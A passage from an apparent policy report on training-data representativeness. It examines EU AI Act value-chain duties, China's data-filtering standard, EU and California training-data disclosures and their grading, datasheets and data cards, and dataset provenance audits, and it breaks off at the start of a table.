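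A developer may refuse, because it has the data, the expertise and the bargaining power, and the retailer is one small customer among thousands. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) warns of a different risk, that suppliers who find the duty uncertain or excessive will stop selling to makers of high-risk systems, including in fields such as medicine. He wants flexible guidance based on principles, and wants to keep high-risk duties from becoming general requirements for every supplier of AI components. The paper's publisher, a think tank called the Centre on Regulation in Europe, received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in that outcome. It states that these members bear no responsibility for the contents.

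Schnurr also shows that the firm that signs the contract often lacks the information. The retailer might buy from a company whose assistant runs on a third company's model, and the seller may not have full access to information about that model. Or the retailer might rent the model through a cloud service and have no contract with its developer. If the retailer uses an AI agent that looks things up while it works, the agent may call a search engine whose owner does not know the engine is part of a hiring system. Schnurr leaves open whether such services are exempt.

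Article 25(4) exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence from its requirement to sign an agreement, but the exemption excludes general-purpose models. The Act therefore appears to require the developer of a small open model to sign an agreement with every firm that puts the model into a high-risk system, even though the developer need not write an Annex XII file for anybody. Signing these agreements would be difficult, because anyone can download such a model without the developer learning of it.

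The Act allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to recommend model contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet published any. Firms can borrow from the clauses a European public procurement network has drafted for public bodies buying AI, or from the Society for Computers and Law's sample clauses. In December 2025 the Commission announced that it would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). A footnote in the Commission's May 2026 draft confirms that the guidelines are in preparation, but they do not seem to have appeared. The rules for hiring systems begin to apply on 2 December 2027, and the retailer will probably have to negotiate its contract before it knows which reading of Article 10 an inspector will use.

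## Rules that apply to training data whatever the model is used for

The retailer has trouble with Article 10 because the duty depends on a purpose the model's developer never had. A government can also regulate training data without referring to the model's use. China limits how much forbidden content the data may contain. The European Union and California require developers to publish a description of their training data and leave readers to judge it. An inspector can apply any of these rules before the model is used.

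### China's limits on forbidden content

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. Article 7 requires providers to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, but gives no figures for these qualities. The standards committee TC260 sets more specific requirements for data sources, content and labelling. A table in Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* matches them to Articles 4, 7 and 8 of the Measures.

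TC260 published a technical document in February 2024 and developed it into a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory. Its drafters included staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek. They aimed it mainly at services that can shape public opinion, and officials can use it when they register and test such services.

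Under the standard, a provider must take a random sample from each source it wants to use. A source can be a website's domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. It must check again after collection, applying the same limit, and then filter everything. An appendix lists 29 types of risk that count towards the limit, including incitement to subvert state power, pornography, discrimination by gender, age or region, infringement of intellectual property and invasion of privacy.

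Another appendix describes how an assessor can check the filtering. The assessor examines at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. The assessor also runs keyword lists or classifiers over at least 10 per cent of the data, of which at least 98 per cent must be acceptable. The pass mark for software is presumably higher because people notice problems that software misses. Both pass marks are in an appendix marked "for reference", whereas the 5 per cent limit for each source is in the main text.

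### What a sample of 4,000 items can show

The margin-of-error formula for the retailer's test set also works here. If 96 per cent of 4,000 items are acceptable, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points, so the true share of acceptable items is probably between 95.4 and 96.6 per cent. The size of the corpus hardly affects the margin, provided the sample is random. The test is a good measure of forbidden content, because a corpus with 95 per cent acceptable items would pass about once in 500 attempts, and one with 97 per cent would almost never fail.

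The score measures only the share of acceptable documents. The corpus that matched the tax office had 95 per cent of its documents in the standard language and 5 per cent in dialect, while the one that matched the clinics had 20 per cent and 80 per cent. If 3 per cent of the documents in each variety are unacceptable, both corpora have 97 per cent acceptable documents and both will pass. The tax office's corpus could also lose all its dialect documents without changing its score.

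If the assessor also noted the language variety of each of the same 4,000 documents from the tax office's corpus, they would find about 200 in dialect and could estimate the dialect's share at 5 per cent, give or take 0.7 points. The standard's checks do not include this step. It would work only for groups that are fairly common and that a reader can recognise from the text. A sample of 4,000 documents from C4, the English web corpus, would contain about three in African American English, and readers can seldom tell a writer's age.

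Checking each source separately can make a corpus less representative. The standard sets no sample size for this check and lets providers use classifiers for it. Members of a forum might write in dialect, with 2 per cent of their posts unacceptable. If a classifier that handles dialect poorly wrongly flags 4 per cent of the remaining posts, the total comes to 5.9 per cent and the provider has to drop the whole forum. The risk is realistic, given what C4's blocklist did to documents in African American English.

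The standard's rule on diversity comes closer to a requirement about the data's composition. A provider must use several sources for each language and each type of data, and combine Chinese and foreign data "reasonably". Assessors check the first requirement by counting sources, so text from two Manila news sites would be enough for Tagalog.

The document does use the word "representative", but for the tools that find forbidden content. A keyword library should contain at least 10,000 keywords and be representative of 17 types of risk, with at least 200 keywords for each political or violent type and 100 for each type of discrimination. The requirement is to cover the types of forbidden content, not the range of people. A corpus with no insults to older people could therefore pass even if older people wrote none of it.

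It is also uncertain how strictly Chinese officials will apply the standard. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced, citing fierce competition and rapid releases in China's AI industry.

### The EU's public summary, field by field

Unlike the documentation for regulators and downstream firms, the summary of training content required by Article 53 of the AI Act is public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its form. Most of the aims the Commission lists concern copyright, data protection and research, but it also expects the summary to help firms that build on a model assess the diversity of the data and, where appropriate, take measures to counter discrimination and promote linguistic and cultural diversity.

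The table sets out the main fields and the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September.

| Field | What the provider must enter | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Languages | Languages covered, especially the EU's official ones | Strong English coverage, "substantial representation" of EU and other languages |
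| Other characteristics | National, regional or demographic features, if readily available, relevant and practicable | The corpus "aims to provide" broad coverage of topics, places, languages and formats |
| Large public datasets | Name and link | Common Crawl, with no link or version |
| Commercially licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of data | An added box marked "Other", with a note about partnerships |
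| Content the provider crawled | Kinds of content and site, including geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics | Kinds of content, such as educational, scientific and government pages |
| Domains the provider crawled | The top 10 per cent by amount of content | Categories of site, with no names |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated them | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |

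The ranges for the amount of text are too coarse to help much. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the top one has no upper limit. Images, audio and video also have three ranges each. The Commission deliberately did not require providers to give the exact mix of sources, so they don't have to state any language's share.

The three fields that bear directly on representativeness cover languages, other characteristics and crawled content. The field for other characteristics requires information only "if readily available, relevant and practicable", so a provider that has never counted authors by region can write very little. The field for crawled content has no such condition, although the Commission allows some flexibility elsewhere in its notice. In that field, OpenAI lists kinds of material but gives no geographical or demographic description.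 A Portuguese retailer reading the summary learns that GPT-6 Astra was probably trained on a good deal of Portuguese, but not whether it was 10 billion tokens or 500 billion, or how much of it came from Brazil.

The list of domains could reveal more. If a company's own crawler covered as many domains as Common Crawl's did in April 2026 (35.4 million), the top tenth would be about 3.5 million names. A researcher could count the Portuguese municipal sites, local newspapers and job boards among them. The list would not show how much text came from each domain. Providers rank domains by amount of content, so a small site like the Manila jeweller's would not appear. Small and medium-sized companies may list only the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

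A provider that takes its web text from Common Crawl instead of crawling for itself does not have to list the domains that text came from, because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset. It has to give the dataset's name and a link. If the link identified the monthly archives, outsiders could download them and see which pages the provider started with, but not what its filters removed.

The template divides data by how the provider got them: public datasets, licensed data, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data. These categories help a publisher find out whether its articles were copied, but they don't show whom the data represent. That would require dividing the data by who wrote the text, when, where and in which language, and a single category such as "crawled" can contain almost any mixture of these. The template also has no field for the uses the provider expects.

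OpenAI does address gaps in coverage in one of its answers, saying that it uses synthetic data to add to domains, languages, tasks and formats in which specialised data are scarce. It does not name the languages, which a firm serving speakers of one of them would want to know.

### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the template into 242 separate checks. For example, a provider's name and contact details share one field in the template but get separate checks. Each check earns 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplied by a weight for its importance. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehensibility. One evaluator scored each summary and then reviewed the scores with a second evaluator, which is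 a weaker safeguard than two people scoring separately.

In January 2026 they looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found four elsewhere, and also graded a data document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.9 per cent for transparency and 97.1 per cent for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33.3 and 24.5 per cent. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by stating that it follows the law on personal information.

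These scores measure how well a provider completed the form, so a provider can score high while disclosing very little about its data. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed data, about which the template requires hardly any information, and scored 87.0 and 94.7. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, scored lower on usefulness, at 71.1, but gave users more information for checking representativeness. Its developers used an optional field to describe a focus on Polish and EU legal and administrative text, and mentioned Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A low score does not prove a breach of the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues scored optional fields as if they were compulsory.

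Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Many more summaries have appeared. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the same team as the January study, reported average grades of about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most had named Common Crawl without giving a version, and Google had published a single document for a whole family of models.

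The AI Accountability Lab's list has since grown to 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab has graded. The lab also counts 46 models that should have a summary but seem not to have one. This table, with a selection of the grades, comes from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
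| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Enforcement has therefore produced many more documents, including some from Chinese companies that had published none in early August. But the leading developers' summaries are much less detailed than those that small, open projects had published early and voluntarily. Pleias, at the top of the list, is the French company behind Common Corpus, the openly licensed collection described earlier, so it has little reason to hide its sources. The lab's page, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the Commission's AI Office is investigating compliance. The office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly and can order changes, but it will not check whether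 particular works are in the training data.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 from 58 a year earlier, and training data were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Here, too, a company can score well on data without detailing their composition. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point on data acquisition methods for naming its sources (the public web, third parties, paid contractors, users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated) in a passage that contains no quantities.

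### California's question about purpose

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to document how their training datasets further the system's intended purpose, which the EU template does not ask for. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, since 1 January 2026 developers must post documentation of their training data before making a system available to Californians. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out the twelve topics the law lists, which also include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), copyright, personal information, cleaning, dates and synthetic data.

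Asking what training data is for makes sense for a specialised system. A firm that fine-tunes a model on 200,000 discharge letters and sells it to hospitals can briefly explain what the letters are for, and a hospital can then ask where they came from. The law applies to such firms because it treats substantially modifying a system, including fine-tuning that materially changes what it can do, the same as building one.

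For a general assistant, the stated purpose of the training data can be as broad as the product. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs and gives the size of the data as trillions of tokens. It says the data help the systems "better understand human language and the world", which in turn supports creativity, science and daily life. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the topics under numbered headings, but its entry on purpose describes a mission to build models that unite emotional and raw intelligence. Neither document identifies a target population, so a reader has no population to compare the data with.

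PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found the same pattern in the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic, which described the data in general terms and gave no details of particular datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to model their filings on these two. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the statute does not require developers to report on bias or measures against it. The statute also has no penalties of its own, and the state would probably have to enforce it through California's unfair competition law.

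Readers can compare the answers a company gives under the two disclosure laws. According to OpenAI's Californian statement, its data collection began in about 2018, while its EU summary dates the content crawled for GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. Both may be true if the earlier date refers to archived pages that someone else had collected, but neither document explains the difference.

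### xAI's lawsuit and the case for more detail

Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law shortly before it took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. If the court applied the strictest test, California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. xAI also argues that the law is too vague, and that disclosing trade secrets without compensation is an unconstitutional taking of its property. In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), the company warned that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection.

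In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. He found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which US governments can regulate more freely, and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The court is considering only whether to suspend enforcement temporarily, and it had not published a decision by 28 November. The law stays in force in the meantime.

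At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI contends that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors which data to collect. California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. OpenAI's California statement supports the state's position, because it is hard to see how a competitor could use it. But if California is right that the law requires very little, the disclosures can't reveal much about whom the data represent.

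Supporters of disclosure have asked for much more. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future, a European think tank, objects that the AI Office accepted broad ranges for the size and composition of datasets, where the think tank had proposed precise figures. In the xAI case, a group of AI researchers and two non-profit organisations argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions that the model has already seen, among other things.

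Disclosure laws can fail even when developers comply. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, argues that current policies often miss their aims because policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The EU template falls short on representativeness because it does not require the figures that downstream firms would need to assess the data's diversity.

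Copyright gives developers another reason to be vague about their training data. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and a published list of domains could help other site owners decide whom to sue. Rights holders therefore have as strong an interest in seeing the list as developers have in withholding it. Developers could mostly avoid this dispute when reporting on representativeness, because the share of text in Portuguese, or from each decade, does not identify any site or author.

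The trade-secret objection is harder to dismiss, because the mix of data is one of the things developers work out through expensive experiments. The Commission expressly kept how providers curate their data confidential. Some developers, such as the team behind Jais 2, have still published their mix. Competitors can also look up the languages in Common Crawl, so the secret is what a company filters out and adds.

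Ranges could protect most of that secret. The Commission could require developers to report each official EU language's share of the text in bands, such as below 0.1 per cent, 0.1 to 1, 1 to 10, or above 10. For a model trained on at least 10 trillion tokens, the "1 to 10" band for Portuguese would mean at least 100 billion Portuguese tokens. A competitor would learn little from this about the developer's recipe, but a Portuguese firm would find it useful, since Foroutan and colleagues found that the amount of text in a language mattered more than its share. The retailer would still not know how much of that text came from Portugal, or whether any of it resembled the application of a 58-year-old shop assistant.

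## Datasheets and data cards for web-scale corpora

Years before the EU wrote its template, researchers designed longer and more probing questionnaires for datasets. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every machine-learning dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do, where the sheet lists operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their January 2020 version has more than 50 questions in seven groups that roughly follow a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They recommend that dataset makers read all the questions before collecting any data.

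One of the composition questions is close to the test in Article 10(3). The maker has to state whether the dataset is a sample and, if so, what larger set it comes from and whether it is "representative of the larger set". The maker should then explain how they checked that it is representative, or why it is not.

But the larger set is the one the data came from, so a truthful yes doesn't show the Portuguese retailer whether the corpus resembles job applications in Portugal. A question under "uses" is more relevant to the retailer. It concerns whether anything in the composition or collection of the data could later lead to unfair treatment of a group. To answer it, the maker has to imagine how the data might be used.

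In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, a similar document for language data. Gebru and colleagues cite it when noting that readers may need to know the native language or social background of the people who labelled a text. Nobody labels a pretraining corpus, so the equivalent details would be about the people who wrote it, and a crawler doesn't collect that information.

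Data cards are shorter and have several kinds of reader in mind. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed the format at Google over 24 months, working with 12 teams on 22 cards (*Data Cards*, 2022). Their template covers 31 themes, including how the dataset represents people socially, culturally, geographically and economically. Each theme has questions at three levels of detail, called telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. For sensitive personal attributes, the telescope is a tick list of attributes such as age, language and religion. The periscope covers whether the dataset's makers collected each attribute on purpose or whether someone could infer it from the data. The microscope covers why the attribute is there and how it might affect use. A manager can stop at the tick list, while a reviewer reads on to the reasons. Makers found the microscopes hardest because they had to write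 down things they knew but had never documented.

### A datasheet for a web crawl

Suppose a developer takes Common Crawl's August 2026 archive and keeps the pages that a language detector labels as Portuguese. The developer applies quality rules and a blocklist, deletes exact copies, and offers the result to companies that train language models. The table covers the main datasheet questions for this corpus, some of them merged or shortened.

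| Group | Question | What the developer can write | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | What is the purpose, and is there a specific task? | To train language models, for no specific task | Circular |
| Motivation | Who made it, and who paid? | Names of the team and the funder | Real |
| Composition | What is one entry, and how many are there? | The text of one web page, and an exact count | Real |
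| Composition | Is it a sample, of what, and is it representative? | A filtered part of one month's crawl, which is an unknown part of the web | Shrug |
| Composition | Are there errors or repetitions? | No exact copies, but some near-copies and pages in the wrong language | Partial |
| Composition | Might some of the content offend or distress? | Yes, and a classifier gives a rough estimate of how much | Partial |
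| Composition | Which groups of people does it identify, and in what shares? | None, because few pages give the writer's age, sex or region | Shrug |
| Composition | Can a reader identify individuals? | Yes, from names, email addresses and phone numbers | Real |
| Collection | When did collection take place, and when did people write the text? | August 2026 for the crawl, mostly unknown for the writing | Partial |
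| Collection | What was the sampling strategy? | Domains with more links pointing to them supply more pages | Real |
| Collection | Did the writers know, and did they consent? | No, though site owners could opt out through robots.txt | Real |
| Preprocessing | What did the developer remove, and is the code available? | Every filter with its cut-off, and a link to the code | Real |
| Uses | What tasks could it serve? | Any task in Portuguese | Circular |
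| Uses | Could its composition affect later uses? | Probably, depending on the use | Circular |
| Uses | For which tasks is it unsuitable? | None that the developer knows of | Shrug |
| Distribution | Under what licence? | A licence for the collection, which does not settle the authors' rights | Partial |
| Maintenance | Who maintains it, and will there be updates? | A contact address and a schedule | Real |

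Most of the substantive answers concern what the developer or Common Crawl did, while most of the questions left without one concern the people who wrote the text. Gebru and colleagues expected this difficulty, noting that makers often assemble datasets from websites with no way of learning who the writers were, and that no maker can anticipate every use.

Some of these unanswered questions could be answered. The developer could label a random sample of Portuguese pages as European or Brazilian, just as the Chinese assessors could have counted dialect documents in a sample. Labelling 1,000 pages at a minute each would take about 17 hours and give the retailer a usable figure, although some short pages would be impossible to classify.

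It helps for developers to state clearly what they could not find out. Participants in the Google studies considered known unknowns as important as known facts when deciding whether to use a dataset. They wanted to know whether a maker was withholding a figure or had never had it, which they could not tell from an empty field.

### Datasheets for corpora already in use

The research group EleutherAI released the Pile, an 825-gibibyte English corpus, and wrote a datasheet for it about a year later. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) covers 22 sources, some of which EleutherAI scraped itself and others it got from data owners or other people's scrapes. A list of sources shows where the text came from, but not how well each source represents the people who write or read that kind of text.

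Outsiders wrote the datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels used to help train more than 30 language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models. The dataset's creators had built it for a system that matches scenes in books with scenes in films. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) reports that the creators described it in a short paragraph and six summary statistics.

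BookCorpus's creators reported 11,038 books. Bandy and Vincent compared the files and found only 7,185 unique books, of which 2,930 appeared more than once and six appeared five times. Ninety-eight files were empty. The creators had chosen only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter, probably because the text had been cut off. Many books contained notices forbidding redistribution.

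Bandy and Vincent also went beyond what the original form requires in answering its question about the larger set. BookCorpus was drawn from the website Smashwords, so the researchers compared its genres with those of 411,826 books listed on the site in 2021. Romance made up 26 per cent of BookCorpus and 16 per cent of the Smashwords books. The comparison is rough, because the two sets were collected about seven years apart and the BookCorpus figure includes duplicates, but it indicates the direction and approximate size of the bias.

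Bandy and Vincent could do this only because they had picked Smashwords as the population. They also considered all books ever published, of which the Library of Congress had catalogued 23.6 million by 2013. Even within Smashwords, someone has to decide whether to represent books or authors. Among the site's free books, a tenth of the authors had written 59 per cent of the words. Bandy and Vincent left open which writers a book corpus ought to contain and whether to include fewer books by the most prolific. Under the question about suitable tasks, they wrote that BookCorpus could in theory serve almost any task in English, but urged caution for all of them.

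A datasheet can itself contain mistakes. Bandy and Vincent estimate that about 3,490 authors contributed to BookCorpus, but their calculation uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185. The corrected estimate is about 3,200. The error is harmless, and readers can find it because the datasheet includes the calculation.

### Newer open corpora

Some recent corpora attach documentation to each text, which is more useful than a separate form. In Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection of 2 trillion tokens, each document has a record of its licence, language and collection, and records in the cultural collection include the year of creation. A user can therefore count the Portuguese documents or remove cultural texts written before 1950, even if the corpus's makers did not anticipate the need. Langlais and colleagues also give token counts for each collection. The government collection, which contains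 financial, legal and administrative text, has 407 billion tokens, or a fifth of the total. A company that wants a model for conversations with shop staff can see from this figure that it will need other data.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) presents a similar collection, with 8 terabytes of public domain or openly licensed text. The text is all in English, so a datasheet for it would need to list only one language.

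The original forms have gaps that newer work is trying to fill. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that the maintenance questions cover who supports a dataset but not specifically how they keep it secure. Datasheets and similar documents also go out of date because, as *Symphony* (2022) notes, they are static texts, separate from the data, that someone has to update by hand. A developer who reruns the Portuguese pipeline every month would have to recount the European pages each time.

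### How completely makers fill them in

Three studies have measured how well makers document the datasets they share. Two looked at Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets and can describe each dataset on a "dataset card" with a standard outline. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that 72 per cent of the 6,758 datasets on the site in July 2022 had no card. In a random sample of 321 cards, only 18 per cent identified who had produced the source data, which a reader would need to know to judge whom the data represent.

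*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 30.9 per cent of the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 had a non-empty card. Popular datasets were much better documented. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 per cent had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9 per cent of those nobody had downloaded. But in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up only 2.1 per cent of the text, while the sections describing the dataset and its structure made up 70 per cent.

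In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets on four sites against a list based mainly on datasheets. Few datasets had at least half the items. The table shows how often some of the items were present.

| Item in the documentation | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Earlier tasks and their results | 95% |
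| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the makers acquired the data | 53% |
| Period of collection | 19% |
| Possible harmful content or biases | 3% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Analysis of the effect on the people in the data | 0% |

The items at the bottom matter most for representativeness. The websites' forms seem to explain part of the pattern. Every dataset on Kaggle and OpenML had summary statistics, and none on Hugging Face did. Rondina and colleagues found that such items are common where a site has a field for them and almost absent elsewhere. A regulator could therefore make the share of each language a required field, though a required field can still get an empty answer.

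*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of ways to write instructions for language models, includes a datasheet for the papers its researchers collected. They answered "Yes" when asked whether a repository links to work that uses the dataset, but gave no link, and "No" when asked whether there are tasks for which nobody should use it. Gebru and colleagues had worded the datasheet questions to prevent answers like these. Pushkarna and colleagues saw similar habits at Google, where teams copied the card of a similar dataset, including its errors, or wrote "N/A" when they were unsure.

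All three studies cover 2023 or earlier, and most of the datasets they examined are much smaller than a pretraining corpus. The studies' percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for current web corpora.

### Whether anyone reads them

Documented datasets accounted for 95 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2023, but this does not show that developers choose datasets by reading the cards. Eighty-two datasets accounted for 80 per cent of downloads, and makers have more reason to describe a dataset that is already popular.

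The more direct evidence is mixed. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, in which the documentation of public datasets was judged "never sufficient" for teams that build models. At Google, 30 experts who made or used datasets could easily name examples of bad documentation but no exemplary one. A focus group there found transparency documents too technical and dense for people outside the field.

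*Right the docs* (2023), which examines documentation for voice datasets, cites a user study that found datasheets help engineers notice and understand ethical problems in training data. People who used one of Google's datasets also reported that its data card was useful, and asked for the template. But engineers who notice a problem may still not choose different data, and a developer who wants trillions of tokens has few corpora to choose from.

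Demand for documentation may be stronger among researchers than among companies. In their 2026 guide to choosing a language model for social science, Stoltz and colleagues make training data one of four criteria. This criterion covers who trained the model, how much text they used and what kind. They recommend starting with small, open models, partly so that other researchers can repeat the work.

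### Hidden contents and unknown effects

A datasheet records what its makers know about the data, and nobody has read more than a small fraction of a web-scale corpus. The non-profit LAION assembled LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web, for training image models. LAION had published an account of how it collected and filtered the images, but in 2023 researchers found that they included images of child abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and released it again in 2024 without the suspected images.

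The datasheet question about distressing content would not have prevented this. LAION could have truthfully answered that a collection of this size and origin almost certainly included some illegal material, but it would still have had to search the collection to learn what that material was and where. Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets do not verify or prove what a dataset contains. Audits like those of C4 can verify some of the contents, but only for the problems the auditors think to look for.

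Documentation also gives little indication of how a model will behave. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, a model trained without academic papers did slightly better on academic questions, while a reader of even a perfect datasheet would have expected the opposite. The share of European Portuguese in a corpus is useful evidence of how well a model will read the retailer's applications, but the retailer still has to test the model.

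A maker can also leave information out of a datasheet, and may have good commercial reasons to. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may create legal risks or reveal proprietary information. When they tested their questions in two large technology companies, product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones if they were grouped together, so the researchers spread them among the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones.

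Outsiders can correct a vague or incomplete datasheet only if they can get the data. Bandy and Vincent got the original BookCorpus files through a security flaw in its makers' website, after the files were no longer being distributed. Nobody outside the company can get the corpus behind a closed commercial model.

### The value of having to answer

Defenders of datasheets reply that much of the benefit goes to a dataset's makers. Gebru and colleagues designed the questions to make people reflect on their choices while they could still change them, so they oppose generating the answers automatically. If BookCorpus's makers had answered the question about redundancies before release, they would probably have compared file names and found the duplicates.

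Pushkarna and colleagues provide some evidence that writing data cards leads teams to examine their data more closely. One Google team labelled people in 30,000 photographs by apparent age and gender. Its data card showed that almost 40 per cent of the age labels were "unknown", and reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. The team investigated and attributed the high figure to the many people who appeared very small in the pictures, then added an explanation and charts to the card. Another team built a set of biographies from around the world to test translation. Writing its card took about 20 hours, during which the team reconsidered how it had selected the data and agreed on a definition of gender based on the words in each text.

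These are two cases, reported by the format's inventors, and both datasets were small and had a clear purpose. The card prompted useful questions because the teams could compare the data with its intended use. The developer of a general web corpus has less to compare it with, but the question about the larger set can still make the developer notice that nobody has decided how much European Portuguese the corpus should contain.

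Both Google teams wrote their cards after finishing the dataset. Pushkarna and colleagues found that this made the work feel like a burden and brought useful feedback too late. The timing matters even more for a web corpus. Storing each page's address during the crawl takes almost no effort, and a page on a .pt domain is more likely to be from Portugal than one on a .br domain. If the developer merges the text and discards the addresses, anyone who later wants to know how much of it came from Portugal will have to guess from the wording.

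## Provenance tools and tracing outputs back to training data

A web page's address, saved during the crawl, is a simple provenance record. Lineage tools use such records to show where a dataset came from and what developers did to it. Training-data attribution starts with a model's output and looks for the training text that matches or influenced it. With access to the corpus, the Portuguese retailer might use attribution to find out why a model misread a particular CV.

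### Audits of licences, languages and creators

The Data Provenance Initiative is a group of volunteer researchers who trace datasets back to their origins, mostly by hand. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets through papers, code repositories and web pages. It recorded each dataset's licence, creators, languages and original sources, and compared the licence with those listed on three popular hosting sites.

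| Hosting site | Datasets with no licence shown | Datasets shown as less restricted than they are | Datasets labelled for commercial use that their makers had restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 58 of 519 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 122 of 462 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 7 of 351 |

The third column also counts blanks where the makers had set a limit, so the last column better measures how many labels would mislead a developer. The researchers suspect that uploaders often mistake a project's code licence for its data licence. After the audit, only about 30 per cent of the datasets had no known licence.

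Licences affect representativeness indirectly, because cautious developers avoid datasets with restrictive or unclear terms. This excludes more data in some languages than in others. In the audit, more than 35 per cent of the datasets in Turkic and Sino-Tibetan languages had non-commercial terms.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 public datasets in 608 languages. It used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the datasets' creators were spread across countries. The coefficient is 0 if every country contributes equally and close to 1 if a single country contributes almost everything.

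| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
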